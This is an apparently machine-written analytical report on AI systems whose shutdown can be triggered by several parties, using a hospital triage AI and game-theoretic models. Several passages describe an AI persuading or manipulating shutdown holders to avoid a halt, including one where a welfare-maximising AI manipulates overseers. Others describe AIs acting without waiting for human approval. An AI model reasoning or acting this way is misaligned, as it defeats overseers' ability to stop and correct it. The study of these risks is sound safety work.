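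A payment of 7.6 leaves the AI indifferent between carrying on and being stopped by the developer only until circumstances change. If the regulator opens an investigation and the chance of a halt rises to 80%, carrying on is worth 5.2, less than the payment, so the AI again prefers to be stopped with the developer's button. The designers could instead compensate the AI in full for every holder's halt, but they would then have to cover every route to a halt, including an order from a regulator that has no button.

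*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* lists another approach, called "ignorance", which is to build an AI that does not know about human oversight and so does not act against it. Each additional party that can halt the AI is one more thing to hide from it. If one of them halts the AI and leaves any trace, the AI could also learn that halts happen.

Conitzer discusses rewarding an AI that wants to be shut down by promising to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. If any one holder can halt the AI, every holder can make such an offer. Suppose the developer asks for a month of triage, and someone else with access to the switch asks for an afternoon spent copying patient records. The AI should accept the second offer because it leads to shutdown sooner. Requiring all holders to agree to a halt prevents this undercutting, because no holder can deliver a shutdown alone.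 It also makes the promise less believable, since one holder who still benefits from the AI could refuse to honour it. Conitzer warns that people may be tempted to keep using an AI for its benefits when they should shut it down.

Thornley's proposal handles several holders better. If an AI has no preference between lifespans of different lengths, the length of its run gives it no reason to care which holder ends it or how many must agree. But the proposal covers only preferences about how long the AI runs. If the regulator restricts the AI to adult patients, the AI runs just as long but achieves less, so it may still prefer to avoid the restriction. It could also prefer the developer's shutdown to another holder's if both came at noon but only the developer's preserved the morning's work.

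Nayebi's AI ranks waiting for the human above its other objectives, so it also waits under any halting rule, provided that its designers define waiting to cover every holder. But the accompanying guarantee that the AI does no harm on average may fail. It requires the human to stop every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and under the unanimous-halt rule, one holder who benefits from a harmful action can let it through.

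### Whom the AI gains by influencing

Thornley wants an AI that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad would allow the AI to cause it, because it may be desirable for an AI to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. When several parties hold shutdown rights, the AI can also choose which one to approach. For example, a triage AI that finds a fault in itself could report it to the regulator, who would probably order a halt, or to the developer, who might not.

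Suppose all three holders are about to press, and an AI that wants to keep running has an independent 50% chance of talking each of them out of it. Under the unanimous-halt rule, it needs only one refusal and has an 87.5% chance of success. That chance falls to 50% under a quorum of two, and to 12.5% under the any-one-can-halt rule, where it has to persuade all three. The odds are reversed for an AI that wants to be shut down, since under the any-one-can-halt rule it has to alarm only one person.

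The choice of rule involves a trade-off between removing the AI's incentive to influence the holders and making that influence harder. In the two-holder game, the unanimous-halt rule removes the incentive if the AI maximises the sum of the holders' payoffs, because they then stop only actions that the AI would also reject. But if its objective is wrong, the AI can escape shutdown by winning over one holder. Although the any-one-can-halt rule is much harder to subvert, it gives an AI that does maximise the sum a reason to try. People want an off switch mainly in case the objective is wrong, so resistance to influence seems more important.

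*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains why an AI's concern for human welfare may not stop it from manipulating the people who can halt it. Clark considers an AI that aims to maximise the welfare of a whole population and sees nothing to gain from human correction. This aim gives the AI reason to avoid harming the population, but no reason to avoid making a halt less likely. The people who can halt it are also a tiny share of the population, so their welfare counts for little in the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the population is 100,000 people with one unit of welfare each, that three of them can halt the AI, and that manipulating any of the three destroys that person's entire unit. If a halt requires all three to agree, the AI can block it by manipulating one of them, which reduces total welfare by 0.001%. If any one of them can halt it, the AI must manipulate all three, but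 the loss is still only 0.003%, and a very small improvement in the AI's results would outweigh it.

Clark names several exceptions. The argument fails if the AI's goal forbids manipulation outright instead of counting it as a drawback, or if people are worse off simply because nobody can hold the AI to account, since the whole population then bears the loss. It also fails if the AI expects oversight to catch its mistakes. An AI that the holders would hardly ever stop has little to gain from influencing them. The argument does not cover Thornley's AI because that AI does not rank all outcomes against one another. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AI sees no value in correction, and *The Off-Switch Game* assumes the opposite.

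### When people mislead the AI about what they want

People can also influence the AI through the behaviour it learns from. In an *assistance game*, an AI helps a person whose payoffs it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people, called principals, whose payoffs differ. Principals need not hold shutdown or veto rights. Each one first performs a task that shows what they value, and the AI then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs.

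Each person wants to maximise their own payoff, while the AI aims to maximise the total, so a person may gain by exaggerating their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues applied a general theorem on the manipulation of voting rules to this problem. They concluded that if the demonstrations have no consequences of their own, honest behaviour can be everyone's best strategy only in procedures that allow just two outcomes, procedures that let one person choose, or random mixtures of these. The result does not rule out honest voting on whether to run or stop the AI, because that vote has only two outcomes, but its limits do apply to a vote among a pause, a restriction and a permanent shutdown.

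They also showed that, for one common way of learning from people, a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. An earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), gives an example in which whether honesty is a person's best strategy depends on who else is teaching the AI. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration in a small grid whose squares had three features. The second person valued the first two features about equally and the third not at all. An honest demonstration served this person best if the other cared only about the first feature, but a misleading one worked better if the other cared only about the third.

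Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations in situations where a false one would lower the person's own payoff. Let β be the weight that a person gives to their payoff from the demonstration, relative to their payoff from what the AI does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is always the best strategy once β exceeds M. In a single-step task, this is because a false demonstration loses the person at least β, while the AI's later action can gain them at most M. With payoffs of up to 5, the demonstration has to matter more than five times as much as the AI's later action.

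Even a smaller stake in the demonstration reduces the cases in which a person can gain by misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people choosing among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. If the demonstration had no consequences for the person giving it, that person could gain by misreporting for one-third of the payoffs they might have. If it counted as much as the AI's action (β = 1), the share fell to one-ninth.

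A hospital that pauses the triage AI for a night has to pay for more nurses, which discourages needless pauses. The regulator can order the same pause at almost no expense to itself, so its order is weaker evidence of a strong objection.

Honest demonstrations can also give an AI too little information. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with one person who always picks their favourite option, an AI can learn that option and lose nothing afterwards. With several people, it may keep losing a fixed amount every round. Suppose the developer values option A at 0.51 and C at 0.49, while the hospital values B at 0.51 and C at 0.49. The developer demonstrates A and the hospital demonstrates B, so the AI never sees C, which would give them a combined 0.98 instead of 0.51. Pressing an off switch has the same defect, because it doesn't show how strong a preference is.

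### Several AIs and one human

Agrawal and colleagues study the reverse arrangement, in which one human can stop several AIs. In their example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager has a kill switch. All three want the firm to make money. Each AI can launch its campaign, scrap it or wait for the manager's decision.

Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager errs as in the off-switch game, with β = 1, so the threshold for waiting, σ²/(2β), is 0.5. Because 0.48 is below this threshold, each AI would wait if the other had switched itself off. Agrawal and colleagues call such an AI individually corrigible.

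If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Suppose the second AI launches without asking. The first AI's campaign then changes the result by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The first AI expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The threshold for waiting is now 0.32/2 = 0.16, so the first AI launches too. The same calculation for the second AI gives an expected change of 0.576 and a threshold of 0.36.

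Both AIs launching is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. By their own estimates, the AIs expect −0.10 and 0.10 if both launch, and about 0.4 each if both wait. Each launches because, if it waited, the manager could run the other AI's campaign and not its own.

If the joint value is u₁ + u₂, one AI's contribution does not depend on the other's. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, in this case, any number of individually corrigible AIs remain corrigible together. But even a small bonus for acting together can break this result. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an AI that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to contribute 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

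The breakdown with several AIs depends on the manager's mistakes, because no AI could gain by taking options away from a manager who always picked the best one left. In the two-holder game, the AI may have reason to bypass the holders even though they never err about their own payoffs. Better-informed and more careful overseers would therefore solve the problem with several AIs but not the one with several holders.

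*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, which presents an earlier model of two AIs and one human, includes cases in which an AI prefers supervision more as the human becomes less rational. These cases arise when the AIs are unsure whether their best moves depend on each other.

### Whether a team can be a principal

A possibly simpler approach is to treat the holders as a single principal, such as a committee whose instructions the AI follows. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes building AI whose only goal is to help its principal guide and correct it. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he says the principal could be one human or a group. But in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) leave oversight by teams and democratic control to later research.

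A commentary on Harms's proposal, *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), assumes that a corrigible AI would by default accept correction from whoever was interacting with it, which in the emergency department could be anyone at the keyboard. It leaves open which humans should have the right to correct the AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It also argues that better engineering alone can't settle whose interests come first, because that is partly a governance choice.

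Even if everyone agrees on who belongs to the team, the AI still has to turn several instructions into one. When one person says "keep running" four times and then "stop", she has changed her mind, and the AI should stop. Potham and Harms want to test whether an AI prioritizes new instructions over old ones.

If an AI follows the latest instruction from a committee, its action can depend on the order in which members speak. Suppose five members of a hospital committee speak in turn, and four want the AI to keep running while one wants it to stop. The AI stops if the objector speaks last but keeps running if the objector speaks first, even though every member's view is the same in both cases. To avoid this, the AI has to know which statements belong to one vote, when the vote closes and how many calls to stop are enough.

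Under the any-one-can-halt rule, the order in which members speak doesn't matter as long as later speakers cannot cancel a call to stop. The committee still has to decide who may restart the system. The unanimous-halt rule requires the AI to keep a record of earlier calls. If one member asks for a halt on Monday and the last one agrees only on Thursday, an AI that counts each day separately will keep running even though every member has told it to stop.

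## How the holders behave towards one another

In the two-holder game, each holder pressed the switch exactly when it stood to lose. Real holders may misjudge the system, leave it to someone else to press the switch, vote against their own evidence, or threaten a halt to get something in return. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have modelled each of these behaviours, but for secrets, juries and property, not AI. The applications to the triage AI are this report's own and use invented numbers.

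### Stopping a sound system by mistake

Critch and Krueger suggest that letting every member of a diverse oversight committee start a shutdown could make the public safer. One institution might accept a public risk to pursue its own goals, and any other member could then shut the system down. The drawback is that any member's mistake also stops the system.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study the same difficulty in a general form. Several people who all want the common good can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value as V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N people takes a harmful step is

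1 − F(−V)^N.

If an action's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

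Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. Their examples include the veto that each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council holds over resolutions. Under the any-one-can-halt rule, the most pessimistic holder decides whether the AI runs. If the triage AI's true value were 1 and five holders made errors of the same size, the chance of a mistaken stop would again be 58%.

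A quorum changes these odds. Suppose five holders judge the triage AI independently. Each wrongly calls for a halt 10% of the time when the system is sound, and rightly calls for one 70% of the time when it is faulty. The last column assumes that the system is faulty 1% of the times they judge it.

| Calls needed, of five holders | Sound system stopped | Faulty system stopped | Best rule if a missed stop is this many times as bad as a false one |
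|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one can halt) | 41% | 99.8% | More than 1,150 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 96.9% | 55 to 1,150 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% | 2.6 to 55 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% | 0.12 to 2.6 |
| 5 (unanimous halt) | 0.001% | 17% | Less than 0.12 |

The last column follows from the strength of the evidence. Each call for a halt multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each silence multiplies them by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. With m calls and 5 − m silences, the combined factor is 21^m/243, which is 0.09 for one call, 1.8 for two and 38 for three. The best quorum is the smallest m for which this factor exceeds

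(chance of a sound system × cost of a false stop) / (chance of a faulty system × cost of a missed stop).

If failing to stop the system when necessary were more than about 24,000 times as bad as stopping it needlessly, the holders would do better not to run it at all. Failing to stop it could well be a thousand times as bad as a needless one-hour pause, but could hardly be a thousand times as bad as retiring a sound system. A pause should therefore require the agreement of fewer holders than retirement does.

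These figures depend on the holders judging independently. If all five rely on the same error report and read it the same way, they will make the same mistakes. The chances are then 10% and 70% under every rule, so the extra holders make no difference.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The holders can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although this takes time and may not produce agreement. They can also follow a group procedure, such as an existing law or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree with its result. In simulations with five people, majority voting did almost as well as knowing the true value. Holders who can't communicate could each imagine a majority vote and act only if they expect it to pass.

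The remaining remedy is for each holder to allow for the curse in her own judgement. When any one holder can halt the system, her press changes the outcome only if nobody else presses, which suggests that the others think the system is sound. She should therefore be more reluctant to press than if she were the only holder. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a case where the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applied to the switch, their result means that each of two holders should halt the system only if she estimates its value at below −0.54, and each of four only if she estimates it at below −1.

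*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this remedy and shows that ignoring the others' judgement is not an equilibrium strategy. In one example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do good or harm. If they all act on their own impressions, a harmful paper has a 98.7% chance of being published. In the equilibrium, a person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, which by the same formulas lowers the chance to 43%. A majority vote lowers it much further, to 1.7%.

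A lone dissenter is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that in the past the unilateralist's curse may have offset too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Holders who profit from the triage AI could likewise invoke it against the only holder who has noticed a fault. Letting any holder pause the system while the others examine her evidence protects against this better than asking her to conform. But the pause has to last until they have examined it, because if any holder could restart the system at once, the result could be the wasteful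 tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

### When everyone leaves it to somebody else

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Such complete inaction may be unusual, since Perez also cites a study of video footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

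*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one member's sacrifice would benefit everyone. Each member would rather someone else made it, but all of them lose if nobody does. *Let George Do It* describes how one volunteer is enough for a group of any size, yet members of a larger group have more reason to wait for the others.

Suppose everyone knows that the triage AI is faulty, any holder can halt it, and a halt is worth 1 to each of n holders. Pressing costs the holder who does it c, in lost revenue, paperwork or blame. A holder who presses gets 1 − c. A holder who waits gets 1 if at least one of the others presses. If each holder stays silent with probability g, waiting is worth 1 − g^(n−1). In the equilibrium where all holders behave alike, pressing and waiting are worth the same, so

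g = c^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody presses is g^n = c^(n/(n−1)).

With c = 0.2, each of two holders presses 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody presses is 4%. With five holders, each presses only 33% of the time, and that chance rises to 13%, approaching 20% as the group grows. Diekmann points out that payoffs in this equilibrium are very low. Here each holder's expected payoff is 0.8, no more than she would get by always pressing.

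If pressing burdens some holders more than others, the holder with the greatest burden presses most often. Suppose the burden is 0.1 for the regulator and 0.4 for the hospital. The regulator is indifferent between pressing and staying silent only if the hospital stays silent 10% of the time, and the hospital only if the regulator stays silent 40% of the time. The hospital therefore presses 90% of the time and the regulator 60%. I doubt real holders would behave like this, but the example shows how badly holders can divide the job when they follow only their incentives.

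Other equilibria avoid the problem because one holder always presses and the others never do, but the holders have to agree in advance who that is. A contract could name the hospital's duty manager as the first to act, and make the developer responsible for acting if the manager hasn't responded within five minutes. Without the second step, the arrangement fails whenever the manager is unreachable.

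The unanimous-halt rule removes this kind of free riding, because a halt happens only if every holder calls for it, but it still allows the equilibrium described earlier, in which everyone stays silent.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, is more hopeful about large groups. The paper concludes that if people are somewhat averse to ambiguity (unknown odds), a large enough group will include some who always volunteer, so somebody is certain to act. The results of Kopányi-Peuker's (2018) experiment in *Yes, I’ll do it*, with groups of three to about 100, also differed from the equilibrium prediction.

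Perez's study of recorded AI harms gives little reason to think that AI systems go unstopped mainly because of free riding, in which several holders who could stop a system wait for one another to act. The study found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing, according to Perez.

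#### Which error is more likely

Adding a holder under the any-one-can-halt rule has two opposite effects. It adds one more party that may press by mistake, and it gives the others one more party to rely on. A simple model with the five holders from the table above can include both effects. A holder has an *alarm* if its own evidence points to a fault, which happens 70% of the time when the system is faulty and 10% of the time when it is sound. The model assumes that a fault is as likely as not, and that a halt gives each holder 1 if the system is faulty and −1 if it is sound.

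A holder with an alarm is 7/8 sure of a fault. If each of the other four presses with probability m when it has an alarm, her own press gains her on average

(7/8) × (1 − 0.7m)⁴ − (1/8) × (1 − 0.1m)⁴.

The two powers are the chances that no other holder presses, first when the system is faulty and then when it is sound. In equilibrium, a holder's gain from pressing equals her cost of pressing. m is 60% if pressing has no cost and 33% if the cost is 0.2.

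| Behaviour of five holders when any one can halt | Sound system stopped | Faulty system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Each presses at every alarm | 41% | 99.8% |
| Each allows for the others, and pressing is free | 27% | 94% |
| Each allows for the others, and pressing costs 0.2 | 15% | 73% |

Once a holder loses more by stopping the system than about 12% of what a correct stop is worth, a faulty system is left on more often than a sound one is stopped. Stopping a sound system is therefore the bigger concern when the evidence is unclear and the holder loses little by stopping it, as when a regulator orders a short pause. Leaving a faulty system on is the bigger concern when the holder who stops it has to give up revenue or take the blame, as when a developer is asked to retire its own product.

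### Voting against one's own evidence

The table's figure of 0.001% for the chance of a mistaken stop under the unanimous-halt rule assumes that each holder votes according to its own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why jurors might not do so when a conviction has to be unanimous. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, and this may outweigh the juror's own impression that the defendant is innocent.

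The same reasoning applies to three holders who must all agree to halt the triage AI. Keep the same alarm rates, equal chances of a sound and a faulty system, and equally bad errors. Suppose the developer and the regulator vote honestly and the hospital has no alarm. The hospital's vote matters only if the other two have alarms. In that case, the chance of a fault is

(0.3 × 0.7²) / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.147/0.156, or about 94%.

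The hospital should therefore vote to halt even though it has seen nothing wrong. The other two can reason in the same way, but if everyone always votes to halt, the votes contain no information. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, a holder with an alarm always votes to halt, and a holder without one does so with probability s. A holder without an alarm must then find a fault and a sound system equally likely when the other two vote to halt:

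0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)² = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9s)².

This gives s ≈ 0.42, so each holder votes to halt a sound system 48% of the time and a faulty one 83% of the time. All three vote to halt a sound system in 11% of cases, compared with 0.1% if they were honest. They stop a faulty system in 56% of cases, compared with 34% if they were honest.

With five holders, s rises to 0.64. The group stops a sound system 14% of the time, instead of almost never, and still misses 43% of faults. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly found that requiring unanimity can make both errors likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

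Whether a holder should vote honestly depends on the quorum. Under a quorum of k, a vote matters only if exactly k − 1 others call for a halt. In that case, if the others are honest, there are k alarms in all when the holder has one and k − 1 when it does not. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium if k alarms justify a halt and k − 1 do not. The same conditions make k the best quorum. With five holders, equally bad errors and a fault as likely as not, the best quorum is two. Even a quorum of three gives a holder without an alarm a reason to vote for a halt, because two alarms already justify halting. Setting the quorum too high in order to prevent mistaken stops can thus make the votes less trustworthy.

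Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that unanimity does better if jurors can talk before they vote or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. Talking helps because jurors who share an aim can pool their evidence. If the five holders told one another about their alarms, they would all want to halt whenever there were at least two alarms. Every vote would then be unanimous, so under any voting rule they would stop 8% of sound systems and 97% of faulty ones.

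Under a rule modelled on a mistrial, a split vote among the holders would lead to a fresh review instead of letting the AI run on. A holder's vote against a halt would then affect the outcome when the others think the system is sound, as well as when they think it is faulty, so each holder would have more reason to rely on its own evidence.

Pooling evidence works less well if the holders want different things. Suppose the regulator would halt the AI after two alarms but the hospital only after three. If there are exactly two alarms and the hospital has one of them, it does better by not disclosing it. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that, in later research, the unanimity rule does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports that laboratory groups have also voted strategically under unanimity.

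The AI might also listen in on the discussion. Critch and Krueger suggest designing it to ignore the committee's private deliberations even if it sees them. They warn that the holders might then fail to notice leaks. A malfunction or an attacker could also later disable this protection and let the AI use everything it had learned.

### Using the switch as a threat

A holder can also profit from its shutdown right without using it. Suppose any holder can halt the triage AI, which is worth 50 a month to the hospital. The developer could demand a share of that value and threaten to halt the AI if the hospital refuses. But if the developer earns 10 a month from the contract, it would lose that income by carrying out the threat, so the hospital may not believe the threat.

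*Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) analyses threats by someone who cannot commit to carrying them out if refused or to holding back if paid. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threatener gets nothing. Suppose instead that the developer would gain 5 a month by halting the AI, because another customer would pay more for the same computers. The threat is then believable, but a single payment wouldn't protect the hospital, since the developer would still gain by halting after taking the money.

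What happens next depends on whether the relationship has a fixed end. In the last month of a fixed-term contract, the hospital gains nothing by paying, so it won't. In the month before, the developer therefore has no later payment to wait for, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Shavell and Spier found that in such a finite game the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the relationship has no fixed end, there is also an equilibrium in which the victim keeps paying and the threatener holds back to keep receiving payments. In the example, this would require the hospital to pay a little over 5 a month.

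In the model, nobody can repeat a threat after carrying it out. This fits permanent shutdown better than a pause. A developer with many customers may also have a reason to carry out a costly threat. If it loses 10 by cutting off one hospital but this persuades 19 others to pay 1 each, it gains 9 overall.

The hospital would pay no more than it would lose from a halt. If it keeps enough nurses trained to take over triage, losing the AI costs it 8 a month instead of 50, and the developer can extract at most 8. A fallback therefore weakens threats as well as making shutdown safer.

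The prospect of a threat can prevent a useful system from being installed. Economists call this problem *hold-up*. Suppose the hospital has to spend 60 on software and training before the AI can bring it 100. If the hospital expects the developer to demand half of the 100 afterwards, it won't install the AI, because it would get back only 50 for its 60. Together they forgo a gain of 40. A contract that limits the grounds for a halt could prevent this, but it might also stop the developer from halting the AI over a danger that nobody thought to list.

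A holder can charge the others for letting the AI run under the any-one-can-halt rule, or for agreeing to a stop under the unanimous-halt rule. In the second case, if the AI costs the hospital 30 a month and earns the developer 10, the developer could ask for anything between 10 and 30 a month to consent. Such a *side payment* would leave both better off than if the AI kept running, but it would reward the developer for blocking the halt of a harmful system. With three holders and a quorum of two, no holder can halt the AI or keep it running alone, so a holder would need an ally to get any payment.

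#### When many parties can block the same thing

The legal scholar Michael Heller observed that many buildings in Moscow stood empty after 1990 while kiosks filled the streets. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed the agreement of several parties, and any one of them could refuse. Heller used the term *tragedy of the anticommons* for this problem, in which a resource is underused because too many people can block its use.

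Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model it with a car park. One person sells green permits and another sells red ones, and drivers need both. If drivers will pay a total of P = a − bQ when Q cars use the car park, each of n independent sellers charges a/(n + 1). The number of cars is then (a/b)/(n + 1), and the value of the car park is

n(a²/b)/(n + 1)².

With one owner, the value of the car park is a²/4b, the highest possible. With three sellers, use falls to half of the single owner's level and value to 75%. With five, use falls to a third and value to 56%. Use and value fall because a seller who raises her price keeps all the extra money per permit, while the other sellers bear part of the loss when drivers stay away.

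If the developer, the hospital group and a data supplier could each halt the triage AI and each charged emergency departments for leaving it on, then by the same formulas the departments would use it half as much as they would under a single owner. Agreeing on one joint price would help, but sharing evidence would not, because nobody in this example has misjudged the AI. Buchanan and Yoon recognise that such agreements could restore efficient use but assume that something makes them unworkable.

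The comparison fits a regulator less well. Buchanan and Yoon note that officials who issue permits may not want money and may be allowed to refuse a permit only with cause. They also accept that environmental authorities with the power to block development have stopped some harmful projects as well as useful ones. A "genuine zealot" may refuse any payment, so the side payments that would settle a commercial dispute may not work.

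To deal with threats, Critch and Krueger propose giving shutdown access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and making it revocable if anyone suspects abuse. The power to revoke access also needs watching, because whoever has it can remove the one holder who was about to stop the system for good reason.

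## Paying and persuading holders to use the switch truthfully

A developer that earns 10 a month from the triage AI can claim to earn 25 and so demand more before it agrees to a halt. The hospital can understate how much it wants the halt. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics for designing rules and payments under which parties with private information do best by revealing it. Most of its results come from work on trade, public projects and voting, so applying them to the triage AI is an extrapolation, and the numbers used here are invented. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) does model a deployed AI directly.

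Engineers who design payoffs decide what the AI values, but a mechanism designer can't decide what the hospital values. The designer can only set what follows from each holder's report: whether the AI runs and who pays whom. A holder may also refuse to take part. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honesty is each holder's best choice when the others are honest. It is *individually rational* if no holder expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.

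Chandra and colleagues separate the two tasks similarly. They call aligning an AI's objective an inner-loop question, and deciding who may operate it, for how long and at what scale, an outer-loop question. Some of the mathematics is still related. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs the standard truth-telling payment with the counterfactual baseline, a training technique that credits an AI agent with the difference its own action made.

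### Pivotal payments

Suppose running the triage AI for a month costs 1, and it should run if the developer and the hospital together value the month at 1 or more. The developer values it at 0.8 and the hospital at 0.7. If each had to pay what it claimed, each would understate its value and hope the other covered the cost.

A *pivotal payment* charges each holder only the part of the cost that the other's reported value leaves uncovered. The developer pays 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the hospital pays 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The developer's own report affects whether the AI runs but not what the developer pays. If the developer claims 0.5, the AI still runs and the price is still 0.3. If the developer claims 0.2, the total falls to 0.9, the AI stays off and the developer misses a gain of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A developer with a true value of 0.25 could get the AI running by exaggerating, but would then pay 0.3 for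 something worth 0.25. Truthful reporting is therefore the developer's best choice, whatever the hospital reports.

The two payments raise only 0.5 towards a cost of 1, which leaves a deficit of 0.5. For any two values a and b that are each at most 1 and add up to at least 1, the deficit is

1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1,

which is the whole net benefit of the run. An outsider would have to put in as much money as the run creates in value.

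The deficit disappears if the designer can force the holders to take part. Each holder owes half the cost and pays extra only if its report changes the decision. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, both gain, neither report changes the decision, and the budget balances. But if the hospital values the month at only 0.3, the total is 1.1, so the AI still runs and the hospital pays 0.5 for something worth 0.3. The developer's report changes the decision, so it pays an extra 0.2, equal to the hospital's loss. The hospital cannot receive that 0.2, because it would then have a reason to exaggerate its loss. This version never runs short of money, but a hospital with a veto would refuse it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) explains that other payments can balance the budget when holders know only the probabilities of one another's values, but generally not if participation is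 also voluntary.

Pivotal payments are also open to collusion. If both holders claim a value of 1, neither pays anything and the outsider bears the full cost, even if the AI is worth almost nothing to either of them. A regulator that covered the deficit would reward the developer and the hospital for exaggerating together.

### Buying one holder's consent

When the unanimous-halt rule makes the hospital buy the developer's consent to a halt, the developer is like a seller whose lowest price is what it earns from the AI, and the hospital is like a buyer whose highest price is what the AI costs it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure brings about such a deal in exactly the cases where it is worthwhile, if:

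- each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent;
- each side's value could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap;
- both sides are risk-neutral, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them whatever happens;
- either side can refuse if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

The theorem covers every possible contract because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, an intermediary could ask both sides for their true values in confidence and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a side could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The theorem therefore only needs to be proved for mechanisms in which both sides report honestly.

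Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile deal happen. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, which again equals the average net benefit of making every worthwhile deal. Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Buyers usually offer less than the deal is worth to them, and sellers usually ask for more than they would lose. For example, a hospital that loses 0.6 if the AI keeps running offers 0.48 for a halt, while a developer that gains 0.5 from running it asks for 0.58, so the AI keeps running even though a halt would leave the two better off overall.

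A halt happens only if the hospital's loss exceeds the developer's gain by at least 0.25. Under the same assumptions, 44% of worthwhile halts fail, but they account for only 16% of the possible benefit because they are the halts with the smallest net benefit. Private bargaining is therefore a tolerable way to settle small commercial disagreements, but it protects patients poorly because they bear much of the harm from a faulty system and have no part in the deal.

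The theorem has exceptions that a contract can use. If everyone knows that a certain kind of fault always costs the hospital more than the developer earns, a fixed fee between the two amounts works. A fixed fee can also work if only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the theorem's assumption about money and show that efficient trade is possible if people want more of the good as they grow richer and their preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

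### Many holders who can all refuse

Bargaining gets much worse as the number of holders grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each party privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and the values are independent. Under mild conditions, the chance that the parties reach a worthwhile yes falls towards zero as their number grows. In one example, this happens even though it is common knowledge that a yes is worthwhile.

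Suppose, for example, that the triage AI stays off until all holders authorise it. The AI costs 0.4 per holder, and the value each holder places on it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The designer asks each holder to pay an equal share of 0.4. Each holder agrees if they value the AI at more than that, which happens 60% of the time.

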